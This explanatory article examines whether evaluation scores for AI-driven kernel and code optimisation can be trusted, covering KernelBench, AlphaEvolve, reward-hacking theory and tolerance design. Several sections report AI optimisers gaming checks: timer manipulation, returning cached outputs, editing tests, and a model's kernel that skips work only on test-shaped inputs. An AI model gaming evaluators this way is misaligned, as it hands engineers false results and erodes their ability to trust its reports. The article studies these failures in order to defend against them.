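# Can the reward signal for AI code optimisation be trusted when the optimiser is a capable model?

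## How a model optimises code against a score

Code optimisation means rewriting a program so that it runs faster, or uses less memory or power, without changing its results. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have long done some of this automatically. Since the 1980s researchers have also built programs that search for faster versions of a piece of code by enumeration, genetic search or random sampling. Large language models (LLMs) have extended this kind of search, because a model can read a program of several hundred lines, propose a different algorithm and write working code for it. The model cannot guarantee that the new version is correct or fast, so engineers run each proposal through an automatic test that returns a score, and the search keeps the proposals with the highest scores. It is still an open question how far anyone can rely on that score when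 the model is capable enough to find the gaps in the test.

Much of the work concerns kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) or a similar chip. Kernels are at the bottom of a serving system, the software and hardware that run a trained model and answer users' requests. Every request runs the same few kernels again and again, so a small gain in one of them is repeated across all the system's chips. An operator with 10,000 chips who makes the serving system 3% faster can do the same work with about 9,700.

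Good handwritten kernels are also slow to appear. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central computation of the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the transformer, and engineers took two years from the release of NVIDIA's Hopper chips to adapt it to them.

### The loop

An engineer starts with a reference implementation, a slow but trusted program whose behaviour every new version must reproduce. The optimiser, which consists of the model and the search software around it, reads this program and writes a new version, called a candidate. The evaluator compiles the candidate, runs both programs on the same inputs, compares their outputs and times them. Computers round real numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the result, so two correct programs often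 disagree in the last digits. The evaluator therefore accepts differences up to a set tolerance.

In its simplest form, with test inputs x₁ to xₙ and a tolerance ε, the score of a candidate c is:

score(c) = T(reference) / T(c), if |c(xᵢ) − reference(xᵢ)| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n; otherwise 0

T stands for measured running time. The search maximises speed among the candidates that pass the correctness check. The optimiser receives the best candidates so far and their scores, and writes new versions from them. Engineers call this adaptive search, because each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. Every term in the formula is a measurement on n inputs and one machine, but the engineer wants a program that is correct and fast on every input it will receive in use.

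### KernelBench

KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton released in February 2025, is a public evaluator of this kind. Much of the evidence on how optimisers behave comes from it or its descendants. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer might merge into one kernel, and 50 complete model architectures. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The model must return a replacement that computes the same thing, and it may rewrite any part of the program in any programming language. The evaluator compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs, then times both programs over repeated trials.

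Ouyang and colleagues measure results with fast_p, the fraction of tasks on which the candidate is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. This makes fast_0 the rate of correct answers, while fast_1 counts only correct answers that run faster than PyTorch. The best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average at the first attempt. Although that figure is now out of date, the design is still in use.

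KernelBench's settings matter as much as its tasks. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another optimisation system, gives the benchmark's numerical tolerance as 10⁻² and tightens it to 10⁻⁴ for its own tests. It also raises the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. Two groups reporting KernelBench results may therefore have used evaluators of quite different strictness. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision by the benchmark's makers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that dozens of the easier tasks had finished within microseconds on an H100 chip, so the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could obscure the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. The revision enlarged those tasks so that they ran for 1 to 15 milliseconds.

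### Selecting candidates and training the model

Engineers use the score in two ways. The first is to leave the model unchanged and use the score only to choose among its candidates during the search. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code optimiser, normally works this way. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that it makes its discoveries entirely at inference time, when a finished model is in use, and that the model gets no training on the target problem.

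Selection alone can greatly raise a model's success rate. Ouyang and colleagues drew 100 independent samples per task from DeepSeek-V3 and counted a task as solved if any sample was correct and faster than PyTorch. On tasks with short sequences of operations, the success rate rose from 4% with a single attempt to 37%. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, so a result with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Extra samples help little when q is close to zero, and DeepSeek-V3 never produced a correct kernel for 34 of the convolution tasks. Feedback also improved results. When the researchers let a model revise its code using error messages and timing data, fast_1 on the benchmark's three levels rose from 12%, 36% and 12% to 43%, 72% and 18%.

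Engineers can also train the model on the score by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Ouyang and colleagues suggested setting the threshold p below 1 for this kind of training, since a kernel that reaches even part of PyTorch's speed is worth rewarding while a model learns. Some systems combine search and training by continuing to train the model during the search.

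The difference matters when the evaluator makes a false acceptance, passing a candidate that is wrong or not really faster. In selection, the result is one bad program, which an engineer may still catch before using it. In training, the mistake reinforces whatever behaviour produced the candidate, and the model may carry that behaviour into its next task.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and it remains the best-documented case of an optimiser whose output runs in production. Its user supplies a complete starting program, with markers around the blocks of code that the system may change, and a function named "evaluate" that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximise. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the cycle that follows:

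1. The system draws a parent program and several other past programs from a database.
2. It assembles them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as a list of passages to replace.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. The new program enters the database with its scores, and the cycle starts again.

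The database favours strong programs but keeps some variety, so the search does not settle too early on one idea. Evaluation can proceed in stages, with quick tests first and harder ones only for candidates that pass, and a user can feasibly use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. In the first version, a fast Gemini model wrote many candidates and a stronger one occasionally contributed better ideas. Novikov and colleagues found that results on a matrix multiplication test problem got worse when they removed the evolutionary database or used only a small model.

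The best-known result is a short formula that AlphaEvolve evolved for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, any processor capacity it still has free is stranded. The formula ranks the machines that could take a job by giving each a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms have their smallest sum when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines whose free processor capacity and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs, which leaves little of either stranded. The team developed the formula in a simulator fed with past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and rolled it out to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements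 after the rollout agreed with the simulator, and that the formula recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

A second project worked on a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size. The engineers collected real matrix shapes from users of the kernel, gave half to the search and kept the other half as a held-out test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's public announcement, credits the rule with a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time,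 though 1% is still a considerable saving at the scale of a frontier training run.

The evaluator did not have to check whether the code was correct in either project. Borg determined which machines could run each job before the formula ranked them, and the tiling rule did not change the kernel's mathematics, so a poor candidate could waste capacity or time but could not produce a wrong answer. AlphaEvolve had more freedom when it edited the compiler-generated low-level code for FlashAttention, in a configuration that serves a model on GPUs, and it made the kernel 32% faster. The evaluator compared each edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

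Google has since widened the system's use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an impact report published that May, calls it a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its next AI chips. According to the report, AlphaEvolve cut write amplification (the extra data a database writes to storage for each request) by 20% in the Spanner database, and found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, while earlier efforts had taken months. Google opened the service to all its cloud customers in July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025.

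The general release of AlphaEvolve made customers responsible for the score. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the customer provides a starting program and an evaluation script. Software on the customer's side fetches candidates from Google, runs them through the script on machines the customer chooses, and sends back only the scores. This suits companies that cannot share their test data or infrastructure, but it makes the soundness of the score depend on a script that each customer writes. According to the same announcement, the payments company Klarna put nearly 6,000 candidates through its evaluator in three weeks and doubled the throughput of a large training pipeline. A director at the software company JetBrains says engineers still own "the benchmark, review, and release decision".

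All these figures come from Google or its customers. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, a trade-press report, points out that Google's announcement contains no independent benchmarks. The 0.7% figure is better supported than most, since Google measured it on the live fleet after testing on unseen data, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Most of the customers' results appear in short testimonials, with little detail on how anyone checked them.

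### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluator without doing what its designer wanted. Suppose an engineer wants a faster program for averaging a million numbers. The evaluator fills a list with random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the reference and the candidate, and accepts any answer within 0.01 of the reference. One candidate ignores the list and returns 0.5. The true average of a million such numbers is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so this candidate passes every test, and it is far faster than any program that reads the data. The search ranks it first, even though it would wrongly return 0.5 for a list of people's ages.

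The engineer's random inputs, trusted reference and modest tolerance are all normal practice, and the fault lies in how they combine. Similar things happen in real searches. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems, for instance, required a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check only finitely many points, so the search could exploit the gaps between them. Specialists do learn to write better evaluators, but it takes time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort spent finding the hidden constraints that steered the system towards valid solutions.

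None of this requires bad intent from the model. A search that changed code at random could find the constant 0.5 and would keep it for the same reason. A capable model finds it sooner because it can work out from a description of the test inputs what the answer will nearly always be.

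## What it would mean to trust a reward signal

An engineer who trusts a score expects the evaluator to reject bad candidates, accept good ones and rank the accepted ones correctly. She also expects that candidates cannot influence the measurement, and that all of this will stay true as the optimiser adapts to the scores it receives. An evaluator can easily be excellent in one of these respects and useless in another.

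### Five properties

The easiest way to avoid false acceptances is to reject everything. A more sensible evaluator might require a candidate's output to match the reference in every digit. It would make almost no false acceptances and would reject the averaging program that always returns 0.5, but it would also falsely reject the many legitimate kernels whose results differ only by rounding.

False rejections seem less harmful than false acceptances as long as some good candidates pass. In that case, a search can make up for them by generating more candidates until a good one passes, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark with 154 hard programming problems, includes nine in which the evaluator accepts only one of several valid outputs or uses test cases that contradict the problem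 statement. Models hacked far more often on these problems. In one of them, the expected output is arbitrary, so a model can hardly pass without copying the answers into its program or changing the tests. Nine problems are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible, because if the evaluator rejects every honest solution, the search can select only dishonest ones.

An evaluator can also accept the right programs but rank them badly. Suppose ten correct kernels differ in true speed by 1%, and the timer is off by up to 3% from run to run. Timing error then mostly determines which kernel ranks first. An evaluator with a precise timer and a slow baseline ranks kernels correctly but accepts some it shouldn't, because kernels no faster than a properly configured library still count as improvements. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of KernelBench, therefore compares candidates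 with PyTorch running in TF32, a faster and less precise number format on NVIDIA chips.

Thorough tests and an accurate clock don't make a reward signal trustworthy if the candidate can tamper with them, for instance by replacing a clock that runs in the same process. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found such exploits in open GPU-programming competitions whose evaluation code was public (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*). The exploits ranged from manipulating the timer to posting scores that no physical chip could achieve. Moving the clock to another machine would prevent the timer manipulation, but an evaluator that tested each candidate on only one input would still accept a lot of bad code.

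All four properties can hold for one set of candidates and fail for another, which is why adaptive search matters. Five fixed test inputs may be enough to check kernels written by engineers who have never seen those inputs. An optimiser that receives a score after every attempt can gradually learn what the five inputs leave untested. The false-acceptance rate is the share of submitted bad candidates that pass, so it depends on who or what writes the candidates. A designer who quotes a rate of 0.1% should say which optimiser produced the candidates and how much feedback it had.

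### Honest error, reward hacking and sabotage

Bad programs can pass through honest error, reward hacking or sabotage. In an honest error, the optimiser attempted the task and got it wrong. A kernel might mishandle matrices whose width is not a multiple of 16, and pass because every test matrix had a width that was. In reward hacking, the score comes from the gap in the evaluator, as with the program that returns 0.5 without reading its input. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists several mechanisms under this name, including fooling a learned judge, fitting the visible tests and manipulating the machine that runs them, and warns against pooling them into one rate. Sabotage requires a harmful aim. The optimiser writes code to do damage after release or to weaken the evaluator for later candidates.

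These differences affect where a bad program appears in the ranking. An accidental bug is unlikely to make a kernel extremely fast, so a kernel with one can rank anywhere. A kernel that skips work tends to rank at the top. A saboteur can choose where its kernel ranks, and one that is 10% faster and correct on all but one rare input would attract no attention. Inspecting the top few candidates is therefore a reasonable way to catch hacking, but it is poorly suited to catching sabotage.

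Some hacks produce correct output without doing the work the task requires. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six types of hack from one training project. In one, the supposedly new kernel calls the library routine it should replace. In another, the model defines a kernel and never runs it. Researchers disagree about whether the act or the outcome should count as hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the tests, even if the submitted program is correct, but does not count reading them. The outcome matters most to an engineer deciding on a single patch. The act is more informative about the next patch, since a model that edits tests it could have passed may also edit tests it could not pass.

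### The formal account of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Their setting is reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) stands for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The true reward R₁ captures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward R₂ is what the optimiser receives. The pair is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

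J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no switch between two policies does this, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true one. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal reward to two policies that differ in true reward. Unhackable pairs are of little interest when they are trivial, meaning one of the rewards is the same for every policy, or equivalent, meaning both rewards put all policies in the same order.

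Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the other two. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can choose at random, the pair becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

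Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every unhackable pair is either trivial or equivalent. (Their abstract mentions only the trivial case.) This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If neither reward is constant and the two rank policies differently, some small change in the action probabilities raises one while lowering the other. Excluding poor policies or requiring almost deterministic ones does not help, because both restricted sets still allow such changes.

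Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is finite, which leaves no room for small adjustments, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line, a condition missing from the original theorem.

Both results bear on code optimisation. A search that selects one finished program, up to some maximum length, chooses from a finite list. One unhackable score for this case gives 1 to every program that is truly correct and faster, and 0 to the rest. It doesn't measure how much faster a program is, but it never ranks a worse program above a better one. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the probability that a model writes each program, so the impossibility result applies and even this score is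 hackable. A model that always writes a kernel 1.01 times as fast would outscore one that doubles the speed 95 times in 100 and otherwise fails, although most engineers would prefer the second.

The theorem for finite lists guarantees that a suitable score exists, but running tests cannot establish that a program is correct on every input. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no realistic search would reach it. To judge a real evaluator, an engineer also needs to know how likely the search is to find a bad program and what it does after finding one.

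### Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are real improvements that run up to 1.3 times as fast as the original. The evaluator accepts all 100. It also wrongly accepts 0.1% of the 9,900 bad candidates, or about 10. These 10 skip part of the work, so they appear to run at least 5 times as fast as the original.

Of the 110 accepted candidates, 10 are bad, so an engineer who picked one at random would get a real improvement ten times out of eleven. But the search picks the candidate with the highest score, which is a bad one if any got through. The search therefore almost always returns a bad candidate, even though the evaluator rejects 99.9% of the bad ones.

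By the same formula as for repeated attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false acceptance among N bad candidates is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ

The chance that at least one bad candidate gets through is about 10% for 100 bad candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. With 9,900, the chance that none gets through is about 1 in 20,000.

Something close to this has happened in practice. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) recorded speedups of more than 1,000x in early runs on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to a few specialised parts of the network. After its first run, the kernel could return stored outputs and still pass the correctness check. A 1,000x speedup is hard to believe, and the developers responded by adding rules against hacking to every agent's prompt. An automatic search without a check for implausible speedups would have kept the kernel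 and built on it.

The formula assumes that each bad candidate has an independent 0.1% chance of passing, but candidates in an adaptive search descend from one another and share mistakes. In the extreme case, all 9,900 are variants of one bad program, and there is a 0.1% chance that they all pass and a 99.9% chance that none does. The expected number of false acceptances is still about 10. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found this kind of dependence among a model's rewrites of its own instructions, which resembled one another more than they resembled the version they replaced. Shared mistakes make the first false acceptance less likely than the formula implies. Once it occurs, the search uses the top-scoring program as a parent and produces more like it, which raises the false-acceptance rate well above 0.1%.

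### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all four have counterparts in code optimisation.

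Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because choosing the kernel with the best measured time partly selects for lucky measurements. Hu and Tang measured this effect in rewritten instructions for language and arithmetic tasks. They chose the best of a few rewrites using 16 test items. On unseen items, its advantage over the average rewrite shrank to between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage. More test items reduce the problem, and engineers can estimate its size and correct for it.

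Extremal Goodhart produces the 5x winners. A shorter running time indicates better code among ordinary kernels, but the shortest times come from kernels that skip some of the work. In causal Goodhart, the search rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, such as a memory trick that fast kernels happen to share. In adversarial Goodhart, the optimiser manipulates the measure itself, for example by replacing the timer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of how optimisation degrades learned rewards, warned that its models were too weak for adversarial strategies and that its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

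How much harm selection does depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers weakens only slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and very large errors are fairly common (a power-law distribution), that correlation turns negative, and stricter selection picks worse candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same formula, selecting one candidate in 10,000 would require about 0.999999995.

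The selection example resembles this second case, since real gains stop at 1.3x while false ones go far higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume in most of their results that the error is independent of the goal, but with kernels the programs that do the least work have the largest errors, which makes the problem worse. The analysis also suggests that an evaluator's designer can do more good by removing a few enormous errors than by reducing the average error.

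### The pessimistic argument

The case against trusting an optimiser's best result has three premises:

1. Every finite evaluator accepts some bad programs.
2. Stronger search finds those programs more often.
3. Selection puts them first.

Therefore, the winning candidate cannot be trusted.

The first premise is easy to support for test-based evaluators. For any fixed list of inputs, some program stores the right answers and returns nonsense for everything else. Fresh random inputs would expose that program, but they are unlikely to expose one that fails on a single input in a billion. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a more general version. They assume that quality has N dimensions, the evaluator covers fewer than N of them, and the optimiser has limited effort to distribute. An uncovered dimension then carries only (1 − λ) times its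 true importance, where λ is the degree to which the score, instead of the designer's actual goal, drives behaviour. The score adds weight to the covered dimensions, so effort moves towards them.

The main objection is that a finite evaluator need not be a sample of test runs. A proof checker reads a finite text and establishes a fact about infinitely many inputs, and Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle, a verifier that never accepts an incorrect program. It may reject many correct programs that come without a proof, but the search can continue. Wang and Huang assume, rather than derive, that all realisable evaluators have incomplete coverage. Their conclusion is also weaker than the premise needs. They show that an optimiser neglects what the evaluator leaves out, relative to the ideal, but a kernel with neglected comments can still be correct and fast. The first premise therefore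 holds for testing and fails wherever a proof covers the relevant property, though a proof of correctness does not make the speed measurement any harder to exploit.

"Stronger search" in the second premise can mean more candidates or a more capable model. More candidates do give more chances of a false acceptance. With capability there is evidence on the other side. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them on far more extensive hidden tests. Weaker models' programs failed these more often than those of stronger models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula that helps to explain this. If a fraction α of candidates is good and the evaluator accepts a fraction ε of the bad ones, the bad share of everything it accepts is

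(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

With α at 1% and ε at 0.1%, as in the selection example, this gives a share of 9%. The share falls to 0.9% if a better model raises α to 10%, and rises to 50% if the task is so hard that α is 0.1%.

This is a good reply for a search that stops at the first candidate to pass, but it is much less reassuring for one that ranks candidates by speed. With α at 10%, the example contains 9,000 bad candidates, of which 9 still pass with a reported speedup of 5x. A stronger model would also have to lower ε, or produce no work-skipping programs at all. Stroebl and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and drew independent samples, so no model could learn from its scores. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in one test environment, where hacking appeared only above a certain model size, along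 with a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. The second premise is therefore well supported for larger searches but unsettled for more capable models.

The third premise depends on false acceptances scoring higher than real gains, and an engineer can reject some of them by checking reported times against the hardware's limits. A chip's maximum rates of arithmetic and data movement set a minimum running time for any task. In an example from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 takes about 137 billion operations and 96 MB of memory traffic. At the chip's advertised peak rates, the arithmetic alone needs about 0.14 milliseconds, so a kernel with a reported time of 0.05 milliseconds has not done the full multiplication. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) calculates such limits automatically for 235 kernel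 tasks on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. If the hardware limit in the selection example were a 1.5x speedup, the evaluator could discard all ten false candidates for exceeding it, and the best real improvement would win.

A capable optimiser can still skip just enough work to report a 1.4x speedup. The gap between the best real kernel and the hardware limit leaves room for this, and it is often wide. Lin and colleagues score kernels so that 0.5 matches the baseline and 1.0 reaches the hardware limit, and their own optimising agent achieved a median of 0.732. A limit on believable speed therefore removes the crudest cheats, and works best on tasks where legitimate kernels already run close to the hardware limit.

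Even where all three premises hold, they give reason to distrust only the score used for selection. A second check that was never used in the search is applied to 110 candidates instead of 10,000. If it accepts 1% of bad programs, independently of the first, the chance that any of the ten bad candidates survives falls to about 10%, and further checks of the same quality would reduce it again. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a program that skips work on rare inputs may pass every check that draws its inputs in the same way.

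## Deciding whether optimised code is still correct

Checking a candidate requires a definition of a correct answer. Requiring the same output as the reference doesn't work for most numerical code, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added.

The order of operations can change the result in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI models. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. A program that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gets 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 both times. A program that adds the two ones first gets 258, the exact answer. With subtraction, the error can be as large as the correct answer. For example, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0 instead of 1, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1.

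Fast GPU code reorders additions almost by necessity, since thousands of threads each add up part of a sum and the chip then combines the partial totals. The tolerance that allows for this usually has two parts. An evaluator accepts an output o, given the reference output r, if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

Here atol is a fixed allowance, and rtol is an allowance proportional to the reference value. KernelBench now sets both to 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers, down from 10⁻².

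### Wrong programs within tolerance

Suppose the task is to multiply 5,000 pairs of numbers and add up the products, which is the basic step of matrix multiplication. The test draws every number at random between 0 and 1, so the average product is 0.25 and the total is about 1,250. With a relative tolerance (rtol) of 10⁻³, the evaluator accepts any answer within about 1.25 of the reference. A candidate whose loop stops one pair early leaves out a product of at most 1, so it passes every time. If the last pair in a real input were 40 and 40, the correct total would be about 2,850, but the candidate would still return about 1,250.

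Inputs centred on zero would usually expose this bug. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the positive and negative products mostly cancel and the total typically lies within about 70 of zero, so the evaluator allows an error of less than 0.1. The missing product is usually larger than that.

Much cruder errors pass tests in practice. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, audited KernelBench's test for softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive values adding up to 1. Each row in the task has 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct output is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a fortieth of the error the test allows. KernelBench therefore accepted a kernel that skipped half of the output positions, and another that stored every value one place too far to the right. It also rejected a correct program, a textbook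 matrix multiplication applied to a matrix and a vector, because rounding alone made the result differ from the reference by 53.5. Martínez and Sorensen conclude that generated kernels should come with formal proofs.

### Choosing a tolerance

The right tolerance depends on the operation and the data. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for writing kernels, reports that correct BF16 kernels differ from a 32-bit reference by at most 0.00003 for softmax but by up to 0.5 for matrix multiplication. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found that the tolerance needed varied 20-fold with the input for a single kernel, the training step of an operation that rescales each row of numbers to a standard size. Correct versions needed 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs and 0.125 on rows of values close to zero.

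Engineers tend to respond by loosening the test. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a widely used serving system, allowed errors of 0.5 while a memory bug was corrupting the kernel's output. The test also compared only a small slice of the output, so the loose tolerance was only part of the problem.

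Sometimes the reference is less accurate than the optimised code. In one of Shi's examples, a 64-bit calculation gives 0.00146491 and the kernel returns 0.00146484, but the BF16 reference returns 0.0018158. PyTorch's default tolerance therefore rejects a kernel that is almost exactly right. Computing the reference in higher precision than the candidate removes this kind of error.

A better tolerance can come from the calculation itself. Shi builds on a result by the numerical analysts Nicholas Higham and Théo Mary for sums of n products. If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers with an average of zero, the total error is at most about

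λ × √n × u × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|

with a probability of at least roughly 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2). The symbol u stands for the largest relative error in one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers, and λ sets how cautious the bound is. In the example with 5,000 pairs, Σ|xᵢyᵢ| is 1,250, and λ = 6 gives a bound of about 0.03 with a probability above 99.98%. That is forty times tighter than the allowance of 1.25, and it would expose the missing pair in about 86% of tests. The bound is also fair to honest kernels when the products cancel, because it depends on the size of the terms and not on the size of their total.

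Shi's tool extends this method to whole programs. The engineer specifies in a precision plan where the program may round and in which number formats, but leaves the order of additions free. On one GPU, the tool caught 116 of 124 deliberately broken kernels, while each of four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. The random-error assumption can fail on regular data, such as a block of identical values whose rounding errors all have the same sign, so the tool also offers a wider worst-case bound.

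### The Wafer case

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that passed its checks while returning garbage. The start-up's agent was working on a KernelBench task for an AMD MI300X chip, and combined a matrix multiplication, a random-dropout step and a softmax in one kernel. The evaluator recorded a speedup of 104.89x.

The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory per group of threads, but the chip has 65,536. The kernel's main array used all of that space, and two small arrays for intermediate results needed another 256 bytes. AMD's software launched the kernel anyway. The kernel read and wrote uninitialised memory and finished in 0.020 milliseconds.

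The output passed because the tolerance was larger than a typical correct value, as with the broken softmax kernels in KernelBench. Each row had 16,384 values adding up to 1, so a typical value was about 0.00006, while the tolerance was 0.001. A kernel that returned only zeros would also have passed, as long as no correct value exceeded about 0.001.

Wafer's staff investigated because the speedup was hard to believe, but the kernel passed again when they retested it by hand. Their checks already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but discarded the outputs. The company now compares those outputs bit for bit. The data this kernel reads from the wrong addresses changes from run to run, so the new check rejects it. A newer version of AMD's software blocks the kernel from launching.

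Wafer classes the episode as reward hacking, but nothing in its account suggests that the model was trying to fool the evaluator. An overrun of 256 bytes looks like an arithmetic mistake. Running the kernel repeatedly takes little effort and guards against this kind of failure, though it would not catch a kernel that makes the same mistake every time, such as the one that shifted each value by one place.

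### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026, researchers at Meta and Stanford released *KernelBench-Verified* to measure how much gaps like these inflate reported results. They tested seven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five independent kernels per task in a single turn, with no feedback from a compiler or timer. The researchers ran everything on NVIDIA H200 chips and scored the fastest correct kernel for each task.

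One study made two changes to the standard test. PyTorch, the baseline, could now use the faster TF32 format for matrix multiplication. Each kernel also had to pass, within a tolerance of 10⁻³, on four sets of inputs that the model had not seen: the usual random numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. GPT-5.5 had the best result on the standard test, a geometric-mean speedup of 1.43x. With both changes, its speedup fell to 0.88x, slower than PyTorch, and no model averaged above 1x at any of the three difficulty levels.

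Some failures on the hidden inputs were blatant shortcuts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but KernelBench tests it only on positive ones. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that achieved a 374x speedup by returning its input unchanged whenever the input had the exact dimensions of the test. It ran a proper ReLU on all other sizes, so testing those would not have exposed the shortcut, but reversing the signs of the inputs did. Other failures were ordinary numerical mistakes. One kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses precision when the two are nearly equal.

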